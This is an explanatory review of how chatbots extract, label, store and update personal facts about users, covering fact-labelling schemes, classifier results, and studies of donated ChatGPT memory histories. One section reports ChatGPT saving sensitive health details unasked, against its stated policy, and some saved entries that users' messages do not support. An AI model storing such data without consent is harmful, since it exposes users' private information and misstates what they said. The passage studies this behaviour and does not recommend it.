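Five of the eight types come from *PeaCoK* (2023), a collection of about 100,000 statements about what different kinds of people tend to be like. Its labels describe the link between two pieces of information. For example, the link from the persona "I am a singer" to "good at singing" is labelled "characteristic", the link to studying music at college is labelled "experience", and the link to winning a Grammy is labelled "goal".

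Candidate attributes came from an existing store of everyday knowledge and from language models, and two online workers judged each one. The workers answered simple questions instead of choosing the relation directly. They said whether the attribute was a quality of the person or something the person does, whether it was one-off or regular, and whether it was past, present or future. A fixed table then converted their answers into a relation, so a regular activity became a routine and a future one became a goal.

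Even with these simpler questions, the two workers' answers led to different main relations for 41,161 of 113,010 attributes, or 36%. The team used the language model InstructGPT-3 as a third vote. All three votes differed in 10,913 cases, and the final count of 102,097 facts excludes them. Experts relabelled 825 of the facts settled by majority vote and agreed with the main relation 86% of the time.

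Zaitsev objects that this format has no natural place for "I have a car" or "I am 25 years old", which describe one person without linking two facts. A more basic difference is that PeaCoK's facts are about singers and waiters in general. Still, when the team added five of them to each speaker's profile in PersonaChat, expert judges found the replies more consistent with the conversation in 54% of comparisons and less consistent in 22.5%. But these facts are guesses about any particular user. A user who is a waiter probably gets tips, but a persona memory should not record this until the user mentions it.

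*Speaker Profiling in Multiparty Conversations* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) labels what characters in the television comedy *Friends* reveal about themselves in dialogue. Its dataset, SPICE, has five types of fact: traits, likes, relationships, occupations and miscellaneous. SPICE needs no duration label because it excludes temporary facts such as "I am on a diet now". Under these rules Mira's trip to Lisbon would not enter the memory, so the chatbot could not ask about it.

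SPICE's annotations also rely much more on inference. When a character remarks that her legs are on the new James Bond poster, the annotation is the trait "boastful". An extractor instructed not to speculate would record only that she modelled for the poster. Traits like this account for 541 of the dataset's 1,427 type labels, more than any other type.

Annotators agreed well on which lines revealed something about the speaker (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance) and somewhat less well on the type (0.71). The team's model found 184 of the 305 relevant lines in the test set but wrongly marked another 487, often questions such as "We're in a relationship?" Given the relevant lines, it had an F1 of 0.60 for likes, 0.59 for traits, 0.46 for relationships and 0.28 for occupations. The model did worst on the rarer types, and had only 89 examples of occupations to learn from.

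### Labelling Mira's first session

Zaitsev's instructions to language models give an order for labelling a message like Mira's on 3 March, about the bakery, her sister and the flight to Lisbon. The model checks validity first, then chooses the referent, the type, the time, the duration and finally the follow-up label. (The instructions also ask how specific the fact is, but Zaitsev dropped that label because annotators could not apply it consistently.)

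The whole message fails the validity check because it contains multiple facts, so a system has to split it first. The sentence about the bakery can stay as it is, because words that refine a single fact do not make it two under the rules, and "nights" only refines the fact about the job. The flight to Lisbon is also one fact. "My sister Ana is a nurse in Leeds" fails because it contains four facts.

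Splitting produces six facts, and the remaining rules give them the following labels.

| Fact | Referent | Type | Time | Duration | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I work nights at a bakery. | Self | Routine activities | Present | Long-term | None |
| I have a sister. | Self | Relationships | Present | Long-term | None |
| My sister's name is Ana. | Other | Demographics | Present | Long-term | None |
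| My sister Ana is a nurse. | Other | Characteristics | Present | Long-term | None |
| My sister Ana lives in Leeds. | Other | Demographics | Present | Long-term | None |
| I'm flying to Lisbon next week. | Self | Goals and plans | Future | Short-term | Yes |

Only plans can have a follow-up label of "yes" or "maybe", so the first five have none. This rule is narrower than necessary, because a considerate friend might well ask how the night shifts are going.

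The row about Leeds depends on the guess that Ana lives where she works. "My sister Ana works in Leeds" would be labelled a routine activity rather than a demographic fact, so how the sentence is split also affects the type.

The flight passes the validity check even though its date is relative, and one of Zaitsev's examples of a valid fact is a trip to Paris "next week". The time label records only that the trip is in the future, so it cannot replace a stored date.

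The "other" label is similarly coarse. It keeps Ana's profession out of Mira's record, but facts about Mira's neighbour would get the same label, so it cannot distinguish one acquaintance from another. Zaitsev suggests naming the specific person as an extension for future work.

### Where the rules clash

In a table of sample annotations, the row about Ana's profession labels "My sister is a doctor" as a relationship, which conflicts with Zaitsev's examples. The instructions reserve that type for facts about the relationship itself. "My colleague lives in Tula" is to be labelled by what it says about the colleague, so "My sister is a doctor" should be labelled a characteristic, like "I am a doctor".

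The rules for labelling marriage are even less clear. The definition of demographics includes marital status, but a later rule gives "I am married" as an example of a relationship. The section on negation keeps negative statements in their original category, but puts "not married" under demographics. Someone who follows every rule literally would give "I am married" and "I am not married" different types.

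Facts about children and siblings have the same problem. The instructions use "I have a daughter" as an example of a relationship, but the paper's definition of demographics includes having children. In the released data, which Zaitsev describes in the dataset card *personal facts msc* (2026), "I have 12 siblings" is labelled as demographic. Mira's "I have a sister" could therefore be labelled as either a relationship or a demographic fact.

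These clashes matter if a program searches by type. Suppose Mira asks for help with a family party and the chatbot retrieves only facts labelled as relationships. It would miss Ana's name, city and profession, and perhaps even that Mira has a sister.

Facts about work are also spread across several types. The rules are consistent here, but the result is awkward. "I work as a doctor" is a routine activity and "I am a doctor" is a characteristic, though they would usually mean the same thing. A former job is an experience, and a future one is a plan. When Mira says on 2 May that she starts at a primary school on Monday, that is a plan, but her bakery job is a routine activity. A program that looked for outdated facts only within the same type would never compare the two.

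Allowing several types for each fact would help. A simpler scheme in Zaitsev's *Using Text Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Personal Facts Classification* (2026) allows this with PeaCoK's five types, so "My sister wants to go to university" is both a relationship and a goal. Under the newer scheme's instructions, a fact also gets every type that applies, but the released dataset includes only the main one. A system that used the instructions directly could keep them all, which would make a search for family more likely to find Ana's profession.

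A fact's type also depends on the list of types available. "I live alone with my cats" is an experience in the simpler scheme, which has no demographic type, but an almost identical sentence is demographic in the newer dataset. Chatbot developers should probably treat types as a search aid rather than as inherent properties of the facts.

### The 2,779 facts and how far people agree on them

All the facts come from the summaries in Multi-Session Chat. Zaitsev removed duplicates, sorted the rest into 1,000 groups of similar meaning and took up to three from each, to include unusual facts that a random sample might miss. The shares below therefore don't show how common each label is in the full set of facts.

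Preferences are the most common type, at 20.6%. Of the entries, 15.2% are invalid. Long-term facts outnumber short-term ones by four to one. Although the sampling favoured rare kinds, only 189 facts (6.8%) are about someone other than the speaker, and only 43 (1.5%) are relationships.

The dataset has few relationship labels, the type for which a companion chatbot most needs data, partly because the rules put most statements about a brother or a colleague under another type. In the simpler scheme, where a fact about another person can be labelled as a relationship as well as something else, relationships make up 133 of 3,008 labels, or 4.4%. The speakers are also strangers playing assigned roles, so they have less reason than Mira to talk about their sisters.

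Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-VL-32B) labelled the facts first. Zaitsev then went through them all by hand with the models' labels in view. People are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen, so Zaitsev's agreement with these "anchors", as the dataset card calls them, isn't independent evidence that the labels are right. A second person labelled 315 facts independently, which is a better check.

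| Label | Two people: raw agreement | Two people: kappa | One person and three models: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 78.1% | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| Time | 86.0% | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| Referent | 88.9% | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| Duration | 81.9% | 0.617 | 0.670 |
| Validity | 90.8% | 0.670 | 0.549 |
| Reason for invalidity | 87.6% | 0.587 | 0.458 |
| Follow-up | 91.4% | 0.530 | 0.758 |

The follow-up label is suspect because its kappa is among the highest when the models are included but the lowest between two people. Anchoring could explain this, although the models may also have agreed with one another because they all applied the same written rule mechanically. Anchoring cannot have been strong for every label, because the two people agreed with each other more on validity than the person and the models did.

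The two people disagreed on the duration of nearly one fact in five. Some of these disagreements may come from unclear rules, but it is often impossible to know how long a fact will last. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) reports that the frequency of different routines varies from user to user, and concludes that the lifespan of a memory depends on the individual's history as well as the type of fact. The first time Mira mentions that she works nights at a bakery, neither a person nor a program can tell whether she will do so for a summer or for twenty years.

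### One encoder with seven outputs

Zaitsev trained a small model to assign all seven labels at once. An encoder, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, turns the fact into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Seven small networks, one for each label, then use this list. The type network scores each of the eight types and "none", which is the correct label for invalid facts. The referent network scores "self", "other" and "none". Because the seven networks share an encoder, the model processes each fact's text only once.

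During training, the loss measures how wrong the model was about each example:

L = (1/|V|) × Σ w_c × CE_c, summed over the labels c in V

V is the set of labels for which the example has a usable answer, and |V| is its size. CE_c, the cross-entropy, is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct value of label c, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one. The weight w_c makes some labels count more than others.

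Restricting the sum to V is called masking. Suppose a fact has no usable duration because it could be both short-term and long-term. For the other six labels, the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 in five cases and 0.5 in the sixth. With all weights equal to 1, the loss is (5 × 0.105 + 0.693) / 6, or about 0.20. Duration contributes nothing to the loss, so the model learns only from the six known labels. "None", by contrast, is an ordinary value that the model learns to predict when a fact is invalid.

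Zaitsev trained and tested each of four encoders on five different splits of the data. The best, Gemma-300M, has about 300 million parameters and reached a macro F1 of 81.6% (±2.6 points across runs). Zaitsev also tested five general language models, giving them the instructions and a few examples but no training on the data. The best of these, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 72.9%.

A lead of almost nine points is the headline result, but the scores for individual labels show a smaller one.

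| Label | Gemma-300M classifier, F1 | Best prompted model, F1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 79.4 | 76.5 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 2.9 |
| Time | 85.7 | 82.3 (Qwen3-235B) | 3.4 |
| Referent | 84.7 | 82.5 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 2.2 |
| Duration | 80.4 | 78.5 (GPT-5-mini) | 1.9 |
| Validity | 84.2 | 80.4 (GPT-5-mini) | 3.8 |
| Reason for invalidity | 59.0 | 53.8 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 5.2 |
| Follow-up | 78.8 | 79.0 (GPT-5-mini) | −0.2 |

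The table uses the best score among the five prompted models for each label, which favours them. Against GPT-5.4-mini alone, the classifier leads by an average of 5.2 points, still well below 8.7.

The difference arises because the 81.6% is a single macro F1 computed over the pooled predictions for all labels, not an average of the seven scores. This doesn't fully explain the figure, since the paper also lists the classifier's F1 for each of the 30 possible values, and these average about 77%. The lead of two to five points is easier to trace to the published results, and a developer should expect a lead of about that size.

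For several labels, the lead is also not much larger than the variation between the classifier's runs. Its scores varied by 2.5 points for type and 5.3 for the reason for invalidity, while each prompted model was run only once. The anchoring may have helped GPT-5-mini, which supplied some of the original suggestions. It did best of the five on duration, validity and follow-up, and beat the newer GPT-5.4-mini on follow-up by almost seven points.

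Two of the open models did poorly at labelling validity. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.2% and Qwen3-235B 53.3%, while a program that labelled every fact valid would score about 46%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 74.1% with the same instructions, so the difficulty does not extend to all prompted models. The comparison includes none of the largest commercial models.

Zaitsev favors the classifier mainly for its speed. A chatbot that labels every incoming message has tens of milliseconds for each one, which is too little time for a model a hundred times the size. This is a good argument if the labels have to be ready before the next reply. But Mira's sessions are weeks apart, so a slower model could label most of her facts overnight.

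A system can also combine a small classifier with a large language model. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the classifier sorts incoming memories and passes a memory to the large model whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if the classifier's confidence is low when its label is wrong. The large model's answers become new training data, and the threshold falls over time as the classifier adapts to the user.

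### Which facts get the wrong label

The classifier labels common values more accurately than rare ones. Its F1 is 95.4% for facts about the speaker and 85.3% for facts about others. For relationships it is 50.2%, though each test set contained only about eight relationship facts and the score varied by 14.5 points between runs. The classifier mislabelled "My parents do not understand how busy I am" as a characteristic, presumably because so much of the sentence is about the speaker.

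The classifier labelled the tense of "I have lived in Alaska" as present instead of past. English uses the same verb form for both meanings, and adding "for ten years" would usually mean that the speaker still lives there. More surprisingly, the classifier also labelled "I used to like Stranger Things" as present, which reverses the meaning. A chatbot using that label would recommend the series to someone who no longer likes it.

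The classifier may have learned to make such mistakes from some of the data. The instructions define an experience as something completed that does not continue now, yet the released dataset labels "I have not finished my degree" as an experience in the present. It labels "I haven't had steak in a long time" as an experience in the past, though both sentences describe something that has not happened and is still not happening.

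A fact may be reworded before it reaches the classifier. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave language models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and asked them to write memory notes. "Am working" suggests that the job could be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, three models changed "am working" to "works" while leaving the other statement unchanged. They never changed "work" to "is working" while leaving "am working" unchanged.

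A duration label based on such a note cannot reflect the missing hint. The same thing happened in working memory systems, and Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 statements with one of the models tested. The simplest remedy is to label time and duration while the original sentence is still available.

"My golden retriever is named Maggie and is nine years old" is about the dog, so the correct referent is "other", but the classifier labelled it "self" with 98.9% confidence. A system that relied on that label could record the owner's age as nine. The distinction between owner and pet is hard to learn from examples because "I have a horse" is a fact about the speaker, while the horse's name is a fact about the horse.

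The instructions define "other" as people the speaker knows personally, and only the dataset card adds pets. A confidence threshold would miss this sort of error, because the classifier's confidence score was close to the maximum.

**Distant goals.** The classifier labelled "I want to open a jiu-jitsu studio" and "I am thinking about starting a farm" as short-term, apparently because most plans in the data are short-term. Annotators had labelled both as long-term, since such ambitions can last for years. The classifier also labelled "I'm going to be a father to a baby boy" as short-term, even though this upcoming event has lifelong consequences.

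Mira's new job is similar to this last example. "I start at a primary school on Monday" describes an event a few days away, which the instructions count as short-term. But if the memory deletes the entry after Monday, it loses its only record of where she works. To keep its facts up to date, the system should instead replace the plan with a question for Mira or a provisional fact about her current job.

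**Follow-up.** Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes look like disagreements with the annotator. It labelled the jiu-jitsu studio "maybe", but the annotated answer was "yes". Under the instructions, "yes" is for clear upcoming events and "maybe" is for intentions without a date, such as "I want to start...", so the classifier was right by that rule. The dataset also labels "I want to join a book club" as "maybe" and "We might move to Alaska" as "yes", which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the rules.

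The classifier has an F1 of 95.7% for valid facts but only 72.8% for invalid ones. It is worse at identifying why a fact is invalid, with an F1 of 71.8% for opinions, 58.4% for multiple facts and 32.8% for missing context. A system could repair the last two kinds, but with this classifier it would often attempt the wrong repair or none.

The validity label also indicates only whether an entry is usable, not whether the speaker said it, so even a perfect classifier could accept facts the speaker never stated. In one example in the released data, a speaker is "a bit afraid of cruises" because they can't swim. The extracted fact is "I'm afraid of water", labelled valid, long-term and a characteristic. Another entry turns a mention of "my couch" into "I own a couch", which is harmless but shows how freely the original workers inferred things.

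### What PersonaChat and Multi-Session Chat contain

Zaitsev ran the trained classifier on 6,126 facts from PersonaChat and 55,795 from Multi-Session Chat. Both datasets are widely used, so their contents influence what dialogue models learn to treat as a persona. All figures are percentages, and the estimates in the last two columns are averages over the five training runs.

| Type | Hand-labelled sample | PersonaChat, estimated | Multi-Session Chat, estimated |
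|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 20.6 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Characteristics | 10.4 | 21.7 | about 9.5 |
| Routine activities | 13.4 | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| Experience | 13.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Goals and plans | 12.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Demographics | 6.5 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| Possessions | 6.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Relationships | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| None (invalid) | 15.2 | 5.7 | 30.4 |

In PersonaChat, people introduce themselves, so most of the facts describe the speaker's present. About 81% are in the present and 90% are about the speaker, while only 5% are about anyone else. Only 2.2% clearly suit a later question, and the estimate for Multi-Session Chat is the same. Both datasets therefore give a model very few training examples of what Mira talks about, such as a trip next week or a sister who has moved.

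The classifier's validity output marks 29.7% (±7.2 points) of the facts in Multi-Session Chat as invalid, compared with 5.3% in PersonaChat. The Multi-Session Chat estimate requires the most caution, because individual training runs ranged from 21% to 40% and nearly all the entries marked invalid contain multiple facts, which the classifier found in 27.9% of the dataset. Most of them are therefore usable once a program has split them.

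The way the dataset was made may explain why so many lines contain more than one fact. Xu and colleagues had workers summarise conversations turn by turn, and turns in the later sessions are nearly twice as long as those in PersonaChat. A worker who writes one line about a long message will often put two or three facts in it.

But the hand-labelled sample, which also comes from Multi-Session Chat, contains only 3.4% multiple facts. The sampling method may have reduced the share in the sample, and the classifier may overestimate it in the larger set, given its F1 of 58.4% on this label. The two sets also seem to differ in their text. Zaitsev looked for training examples among the 55,795 facts and found only 183 exact matches, although the training portion contained about 1,900. The larger set may therefore contain summaries that are longer or combine more facts.

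Zaitsev describes the estimated rates as lower bounds, but these results don't rule out that they are too high. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen lines from the larger set by hand would settle the question. Until then, researchers who train on Multi-Session Chat should split bundled lines first and not treat 30% as a measured error rate.

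## What commercial assistants store about their users

The speakers in PersonaChat and Multi-Session Chat were strangers playing roles, so these datasets cannot show what a chatbot stores about people who use it for months. Companies rarely share those records. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and some users have given their copies to researchers.

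### 2,050 entries from donated histories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and 58 were men.

At the time, ChatGPT saved personal facts as separate sentences, using an internal tool called "bio". Each save left the message "model set context updated" in the user's history. The researchers searched for this message and used it to find the saved text and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 participants. The conversations containing these entries had 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one in eleven. The entries record what ChatGPT saved, and users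 may have deleted some of them later.

The team counted the entries users had asked for by searching the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 entries (4.1%) followed such a request. The trigger words listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still describes saved memories as details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but about one entry in 25 fits that description. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* more accurately includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

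A low share of requested entries isn't a fault in itself, since Mira should not have to add "remember that" when she mentions her sister. But users may not know about entries they never asked for, and they are unlikely to correct them.

The researchers used GPT-4o to label what the entries contained. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and data from the law's special categories, most often health, in 7%. These figures are rough, since two researchers who labelled 100 entries by hand agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% also depends on a narrow reading of the GDPR. The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably covers every entry in an account under someone's name.

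OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. The 7% comes to about 140 entries, but users requested only 84 entries of any kind. Even if every request had been about something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved dozens of these entries without being asked. The policy could have worked as described only if the labels or the count of requests were badly wrong.

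About half the entries (52%) recorded a mental state. Of these, 73% contained a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief, and an entry could contain more than one. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o on these labels 93% of the time. "Desire" includes ordinary preferences and goals, so many of these entries are less intimate than the term suggests and would fit Zaitsev's types for preferences and plans. But some entries are very private. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Loneliness may pass within weeks, but an undated entry gives no indication that it has.

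Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies to quit cannabis. In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged that 87% to 91% of the reworded versions still got useful answers. Rewording keeps private facts out of memory, but it also removes context that some users would want the chatbot to have next time.

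### How closely the entries follow what users said

The paper's abstract reports that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". The figure is the share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, averaged over all entries, so a false entry can still score highly.

The average also depends on how much text the researchers compared with each entry. It was 47% for the message that triggered the save and 63% when they added the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. It rose to 70% with earlier memories from that conversation, and to 84% with the full history. Some of this increase is inevitable because a longer text contains more words. The full history also included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so a mistake repeated from one of them counted as a match.

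Suppose a chatbot saves "User's neighbour Ana is a nurse in York" after reading Mira's three messages. Seven of the eight words appear in the messages, an overlap of 88%, but the entry combines facts about two different women. The true entry "User's sister Ana lives in York" has an overlap of only 67%, because Mira never wrote "User's" or "lives".

A second test is more informative. GPT-4o read each entry with the user's history and rated how well the history supported it.

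| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or paraphrased and summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers checked 50 entries, ten from each point on the five-point scale, and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. The bottom two rows total about 185 entries, nearly three for each participant who had any.

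These ratings measure whether the text supports an entry, not whether the entry is true. One participant uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the participant's name. GPT-4o could not see the file, so it judged the entry from the message alone and gave the lowest rating to a name that may well be correct. A false entry that the text seems to support is harder to detect. If Mira pasted in a friend's letter beginning "I have ten years' experience as an engineer" and asked for corrections, an entry attributing that experience to Mira could count as directly stated.

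One participant wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this entry as weakly supported. The entry is probably true, but the participant could have been choosing music for someone else's party. If ChatGPT had saved the request and its date instead, a later model could have inferred the same preference without treating it as a fact.

An odder entry began with a request to change a named person's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT saved that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The person was probably a fictional character, since the user was free to change their occupation. The user didn't mention fashion in the request, so the new job presumably came from ChatGPT's reply. The entry doesn't mark the person as fictional, so a model that reads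 it months later could mistake the character for one of the user's friends.

A few words can prevent this, as in another entry. A user had written about changing the powers of a senate "in this model", and ChatGPT kept the setting by including the words "in their model", so the entry remains true.

### A larger study of health information

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. Only 4.64% of the updates followed a command, even though the search for commands covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. This is close to the earlier 4.1%, so missed requests in other languages probably don't explain why that figure was so low.

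The study's health figures need more caution. Llama 3.3, an open model, labelled 41% of the memory entries as containing health information. But it gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text without personal health data. By that rule, at most 18% of the entries could contain such data.

The likely cause is a category for age, gender or occupation mentioned as background to a medical question. It accounts for 62% of the supposed health entries, and the model probably applied it to many entries that mentioned a job or an age but nothing medical. Without this category, 15.5% of the entries remain, which fits the risk scores much better.

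The model also had instructions to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT recorded a relative's illness as the user's.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into permanent traits, and they give examples with altered details, such as an entry about a "persistent dry cough". An undated entry can make a passing symptom look permanent, but their counts don't show that this was common. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4.3% of those in memory. The share with a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6% in both, which gives little support to their claim that memory disproportionately retained the riskiest details.

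### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember in late 2026

All three assistants can now save or use personal details without the user asking, but they differ in how they store these details. During 2026, ChatGPT moved from separate entries towards a running summary, while Claude moved in the opposite direction.

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. A year later it added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, explains that saved entries tended to become outdated and introduces a new memory system built on the background process. In OpenAI's example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

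Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores of ChatGPT's 2025 and 2026 memory designs on OpenAI's own tests. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. "Long-term accuracy", which apparently measures whether answers take account of the passage of time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the new design still failed about a quarter of the time on that test.

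Claude's older memory was a summary that it updated every 24 hours, and some Enterprise customers still have it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds to a set of short files, one for each topic, while the user is chatting. If a user mentions a changed deadline in one conversation, Claude can therefore use it in the next. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the switch to 25 August.

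Google says Gemini can draw on a user's instructions, past chats and connected Google apps. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page, new in November, that sorts remembered details into categories such as relationships and work. Google officially offers the page only to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge could also open it in a browser with a free account outside the country.

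| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the memory | Running summary by default; some users can switch back to separate entries | Short files, one per topic | Details grouped by category on the summary page |
| When it changes | Continually, through a background process | During the chat | Timing unclear |
| How users inspect it | A summary page that omits some details; sources under some replies | A list of all topics in the settings | A summary page with a history of changes |
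| How users correct it | Type a correction or highlight the text that is wrong | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Edit or remove a detail |

The difference in form affects how easily a user can find an error. If Claude has stored a wrong fact about Mira's sister, Mira can open the topic and read it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, so Mira could find no mistake in the summary and still get a reply based on one. She might find the old chat through the list of sources under the reply, but that list can also be incomplete.

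In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes a fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the entry, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's topics remain after the chats they came from are deleted. Under the older design, deleting a conversation also removed its information from the summary.

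The companies treat sensitive facts differently. Claude does not save facts about health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting. With the setting on, it shows a notice each time it saves such a fact. It never saves some details, including immigration status and criminal history, even on request. OpenAI warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, which is more cautious than the promise about health details.

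### Which findings may no longer hold for ChatGPT

Both studies examined the separate entries that ChatGPT saved during conversations. Zaman and Hoque note that saving separate entries was no longer the default by September 2026. Their percentages describe the older system, which some users can turn back on, not the running summary.

The share of entries that users requested is the hardest figure to apply to ChatGPT's new memory system. A background process can combine remarks from many chats, so researchers may not have a single message to check before each update. Explicit requests probably account for an even smaller part of what ChatGPT uses now, since OpenAI designed the new system to depend on them less.

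A process that reads several conversations could improve or worsen the results on faithfulness. Reading them together might reveal that the fashion director was a character in a story, or that the Nirvana request was for a party. The process could also merge Mira's sister and neighbour into one Ana, and this error would be harder to trace because the summary need not correspond to any one message. OpenAI's published scores do not separate these cases.

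The findings on sensitive information may also be out of date, because OpenAI has changed both the memory system and its description of it. The ChatGPT figures do not apply to Claude either. Claude's topic files are separate and editable, like the older ChatGPT entries, but Anthropic uses a different model and different rules. Zaman and Hoque say Claude's memory relies mainly on material that users manage themselves, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of automatic saving.

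Repeating the studies on the new ChatGPT design will be difficult because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, users' exported data no longer includes memory entries. Researchers could ask participants to copy their summary pages instead, but the copies would omit any information ChatGPT uses but does not display.

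## Dating facts and replacing those that change

By 20 March, two of the entries from Mira's first conversation are out of date. She has been to Lisbon, and her sister Ana has moved from Leeds to York. A program with a calendar could have detected that the flight date had passed, but it could have learned about Ana's move only from a message from Mira.

### Three kinds of date

A personal fact has a date when the speaker said it, a period when it was true, and a period when the memory treated it as current. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) distinguishes the two periods and uses a stored fact's start and end dates to mark when the memory treated it as current, rather than when it was true.

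| Fact | When Mira said it | When it was true | When the memory treats it as current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives in Leeds | 3 March | Until she moved, probably between 3 and 20 March | 3 to 20 March |
| Ana lives in York | 20 March | Since the move | From 20 March |
| Mira is going to fly to Lisbon | 3 March | Until the flight, in the week of 9 March | 3 to 15 March |
| Mira has been to Lisbon | 20 March | Since the trip | From 20 March |

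The last two columns differ because news of a change arrives late. For up to 17 days the memory listed the wrong city for Ana, and no design could have prevented that. The difference also matters for questions about the past. If Mira asks where Ana was living on 12 March, the last column gives Leeds, but Mira's messages show only that Ana had moved by 20 March.

The update prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) requires a state's start date to stay tied to the day the conversation first disclosed it. This is useful because many systems rewrite their entries. If a system merged the York entry with other facts in June and dated the result June, Ana would appear to have only just moved. The date of 20 March may be later than the move, but she had moved by then.

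### When a plan runs out

The system can expire the Lisbon plan only if it stored the date as "the week of 9 March" rather than "next week". From 16 March it should stop presenting the flight as upcoming, but it shouldn't assume that Mira went, since she could have fallen ill or changed her mind. Until she mentions the trip, the entry should be something like "planned to fly to Lisbon in the week of 9 March; outcome unknown", which also lets the chatbot ask whether she went. After her message on 20 March, the system can record the trip as a past event.

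OpenAI's published example changes "You're going to Singapore" directly to "You went". If the process relies only on the date, it will record cancelled trips as having happened.

Facts that are true only during a trip have to expire when it ends. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is back home in California asks for takeaway food that is still available that night. With a stale memory, ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning. On OpenAI's own test of whether ChatGPT takes account of passing time, the 2024 version of its memory scored 9.4% and the 2026 version scored 75.1%, as quoted in *Supersede* (Patel, 2026).

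### Comparing each new sentence with each old one

PLATO-LTM replaced an old fact only if the new one was almost identical to it, so it would probably have kept both of Ana's cities. In *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to judge how two sentences relate instead of how similar they are.

Their data were Korean conversations about everyday subjects such as health, sleep and family, with one or two weeks between sessions. After each session, a language model summarised what the user had said in a few sentences. The classifier then compared every new sentence with every sentence already in memory and chose one of four operations.

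| Operation | What stays | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | The old sentence | Lost appetite and doesn't eat much | Lost appetite |
| REPLACE | The new sentence | Living alone | Being with daughter for a while |
| APPEND | Both | Has a dog | The dog likes carrots |
| DELETE | Neither | Had sore throat | Throat is fully recovered |

DELETE, the least obvious of the four operations, removes both sentences. Once the user's throat is better, neither seems worth keeping, and Bae and colleagues feared that any mention of the illness might lead the chatbot to bring it up again. But the chatbot then cannot answer if the user asks when they were last ill.

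A new fact can replace an old one without contradicting it, so logic alone is not enough to choose the operation. For example, "went to the hospital" should replace "planning to see a doctor", just as Mira's remark about Lisbon should replace her plan. A model trained only to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another chose correctly for 71.5% of 300 test pairs. Further training on labelled examples raised this to 84.1%, close to the 87.5% rate at which individual annotators agreed with the majority label.

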